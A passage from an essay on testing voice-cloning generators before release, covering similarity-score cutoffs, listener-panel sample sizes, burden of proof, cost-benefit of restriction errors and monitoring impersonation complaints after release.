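These designs work better in sequence than as alternatives. Under its framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests with cutoffs it sets in advance, and can follow them with "deep dives", which may include expert testing and laboratory studies. A voice generator can be tested the same way, with a similarity score as the automated test and a listening panel as the deep dive.

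In the first stage, the evaluator uses the score only to clear weak systems. The cutoff should be low enough that convincing generators almost never fall below it. A generator that scores above the cutoff goes on to a listening test, but its score doesn't count as proof of danger. This limits the damage from training on the score, because inflating similarity only leads to an unnecessary listening test.

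A developer could still lower the score to escape the test, so the evaluator should also send a random sample of low-scoring generators to listeners. Past results can't replace these spot checks. Even if none of 20 generators that listeners found convincing scored below the cutoff, the true share of convincing generators that would do so could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The first stage should also test each generator at its best settings. OpenAI treats even well-designed capability tests as a lower bound on what determined people will later get out of a model.

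A low similarity score rules out only the risk that a generator can impersonate particular people. A generator that can't imitate a listener's daughter may still produce a convincing bank employee whom the listener has never met, so that risk needs a separate real-or-fake test.

In the second stage, listeners take a same-speaker test. Suppose they accept 69% of real pairs, as in VIPBench, and the evaluator wants to know whether clones come within five percentage points. If the clones are in fact exactly as convincing, the number of judgments needed for each kind of pair is

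n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 / 0.05² ≈ 1,060

The value 1.645 sets the chance of wrongly declaring parity at 5% when the true gap is five points, and 0.842 sets the chance of correctly declaring parity at 80% when there is no gap.

If each person judges 40 pairs and separate panels hear the clones and the real recordings, clustering like that in Barrington and colleagues' same-speaker data would raise the requirement to about 6,800 judgments for each kind, or roughly 340 people in total. Paying them $15 an hour for a 20-minute test would cost about $1,700. Preparing the clips and checking the answers would add to that, and each additional language needs its own panel, but a company that can afford to train a major new voice model can still afford this. The argument that only automated scores are practical applies to weekly updates, where the developer can use the score to check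 whether anything has changed enough to justify a new panel.

The evaluator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. One version of the rule restricts a generator only if the test shows that the gap is smaller than five points. The other restricts it unless the test shows that the gap is larger. Suppose that listeners accept 69% of real pairs and 66% of clones, with 1,060 judgments of each. The gap is three points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 6.3. The interval includes five, so the test hasn't shown whether the gap is smaller or larger than five points. The evaluator would therefore release the generator under the first version and restrict it under the second.

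The second version is clearly better for a safety rule, partly because the first rewards developers for running small tests. With only 100 judgments of each kind, a generator whose clones were exactly as convincing as real recordings would go unrestricted about 81% of the time under the first version, but less than 1% of the time under the second. The second version would also give a developer with a weak generator a good reason to pay for a larger panel.

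A five-point margin may still be too narrow. In VIPBench, listeners accepted 69% of real recordings and 59% of clones. With 1,060 judgments of each kind, a gap like that would have an interval from about 6.6 to 13.4 points, so both versions of the rule would release the generator even though listeners accepted most of its clones. With a 20-point margin under the second version, a developer would have to show that acceptance of clones was more than 20 points below the rate for real recordings, or under 49% here. The right margin depends on how much successful impersonation people are prepared to tolerate, which statistics can't determine.

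### Matching the response to the release

A generator that fails the listener test can sometimes still be released. The third stage covers how people would use it. The table applies this stage to three ways of releasing one generator.

| Release | What limits misuse | Response to a failed listener test |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices only | A check on the output blocks other voices | Have testers try to defeat the check, and release if it holds |
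| Custom voices for approved customers | The developer can check consent, keep records and close accounts | Require proof that the speaker agreed, and cap the number of new voices |
| Downloadable model | The developer has no control after release | Decide beforehand whether the benefits justify misuse that nobody can undo |

A system that can hold a live conversation deserves stricter limits than one that only produces recordings, since it can answer questions and adapt to what the listener says. When automated calls are as cheap as they were in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, capping the number of calls could reduce losses more than slightly lowering voice quality would. For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks speech in both directions during the conversation and can end the call in higher-risk cases. This safeguard isn't available for a model people run on their own computers.

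A change in access should reopen the decision even if the generator itself hasn't changed. OpenAI's list of changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date includes releasing a model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). But according to Fortune, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned voice generator may imitate a particular person better than the version listeners judged.

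### What each mistake costs

A missed danger leaves people exposed to impersonation. A false alarm also hurts people, including those who have lost their speech and could have had their old voice back. Let M be the cost of releasing a dangerous generator without safeguards and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the evidence gives a probability p that the generator is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when

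p × M > (1 − p) × F

An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a generator is dangerous should restrict it if missing a danger is more than four times as bad as raising a false alarm. The evidence alone doesn't determine whether to restrict the generator, so two evaluators with the same listener data can reasonably disagree.

The same costs determine whether a listener test is worthwhile. In the earlier example of ten invented generators, the six with the highest similarity scores included three dangerous and three harmless ones, which the score couldn't separate. The table assumes a listener test that wrongly clears 5% of dangerous generators and wrongly restricts 20% of harmless ones. It gives the expected total cost of three policies for those six generators, counting each false alarm as 1 and leaving out the cost of the test.

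| Policy | Missed danger costs 0.1 | Missed danger costs 5 | Missed danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release all six | 0.3 | 15 | 60 |
| Restrict all six | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Let a listener test decide | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Each policy does the least harm in one column. When a missed danger does very little harm, testing isn't worthwhile because it would wrongly restrict some harmless generators. When a missed danger does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, even a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous generator is too high, and the evaluator should restrict all six based on the score alone. Testing is the best policy when a missed danger does between about a fifth and 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. A larger panel would make fewer errors and widen that range.

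The best argument for a fixed score is that even a crude one with many false alarms may be good enough when the possible harm is extreme and the restriction is mild. But how much a false alarm harms honest users depends on the restriction. Proving that a speaker has agreed takes them a few minutes, whereas they lose the product entirely if the developer refuses to release the generator. A developer could therefore require proof of consent for every system above a low similarity score and withhold only those that also fail the listener test.

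### When public tools already pass

Companies already sell convincing synthetic speech, at least in English, as the listening tests of ElevenLabs and PlayHT showed. A developer can fairly object that withholding another generator of the same quality will inconvenience honest customers without stopping fraudsters, who can use a competitor's.

How far that objection holds depends on how many would-be fraudsters would actually switch. If misuse of the new product would cause harm m, and a share s of that harm would happen anyway through other tools, a perfect safeguard prevents

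m × (1 − s)

Suppose m is $10 million and s is 90%. A perfect safeguard then prevents $1 million of harm. A consent check that costs honest users $200,000 in time and trouble is worthwhile, but a ban that costs them $5 million is not. Nobody has good estimates of s for voice cloning. It is probably lower for opportunists, who may use whatever app they already have, than for organised groups.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in its three tracked categories if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is meant to prevent a race in which each company cites the other's weaker rules. Developers of voice generators could adopt the same conditions, although OpenAI's rule doesn't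 cover voice.

A threshold also remains useful where public tools can't yet match the model being evaluated. A model may offer nothing new for imitating strangers in recorded English messages but could still be the first to clone voices well in a less widely spoken language or to keep up an imitation throughout a live call. The evaluator should run a separate listener test for each use and compare the model with the best public tool. Downloadable models need a stricter standard than hosted services of the same quality, because the developer can't correct a mistake after release.

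Once convincing voice cloning is widespread, developers learn more from tracking misuse than from retesting whether clones are convincing. A company that hosts a cloning service can count attempts to clone a voice without consent and confirmed complaints from people whose voices customers have copied, and it can measure how long it takes to stop each case. OpenAI monitors GPT-Live with the same system it uses for its text models and says this lets it measure how common abuse is. Publishing those rates for impersonation would give outsiders evidence of how often it happens, which similarity scores can't provide.

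The counts should cover more than stolen money. Sharma and colleagues cite a high school athletic director who used a cloned voice to make it seem that the principal had made racist remarks. They also count psychological distress and loss of control over one's own voice as harms, and argue that safeguards should account for how exposed people are. A voice actor or minor internet personality may have hours of speech online but few of the legal resources a film star can use to get a clone removed. A developer could make consent checks stricter for voices that are easy to find online and give their owners a quick way to complain.

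Monitoring needs its own thresholds, set in advance so that a company can't explain away every bad month. Suppose a service usually receives ten confirmed impersonation complaints a month. If nothing had changed and the complaints were independent, 20 or more would arrive in only about one month in 290, so a count of 20 would justify tighter access while the company investigates. The company should divide the count by the number of voices cloned, or an increase in customers will look like an increase in abuse. Complaints can also rise because victims have learned where to report impersonation, or stay low because victims never discover which product the impostor used.

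Nobody can count attempts made with downloadable models, so evidence has to come from banks, phone companies and investigators who preserve the recordings. Regular listener tests of the best public generators can supply some of the missing evidence by showing when clones become convincing in a new language or over a new kind of call. Banks and families would then know that recognising a voice is no longer enough to identify a caller, whether or not any developer had restricted its product.
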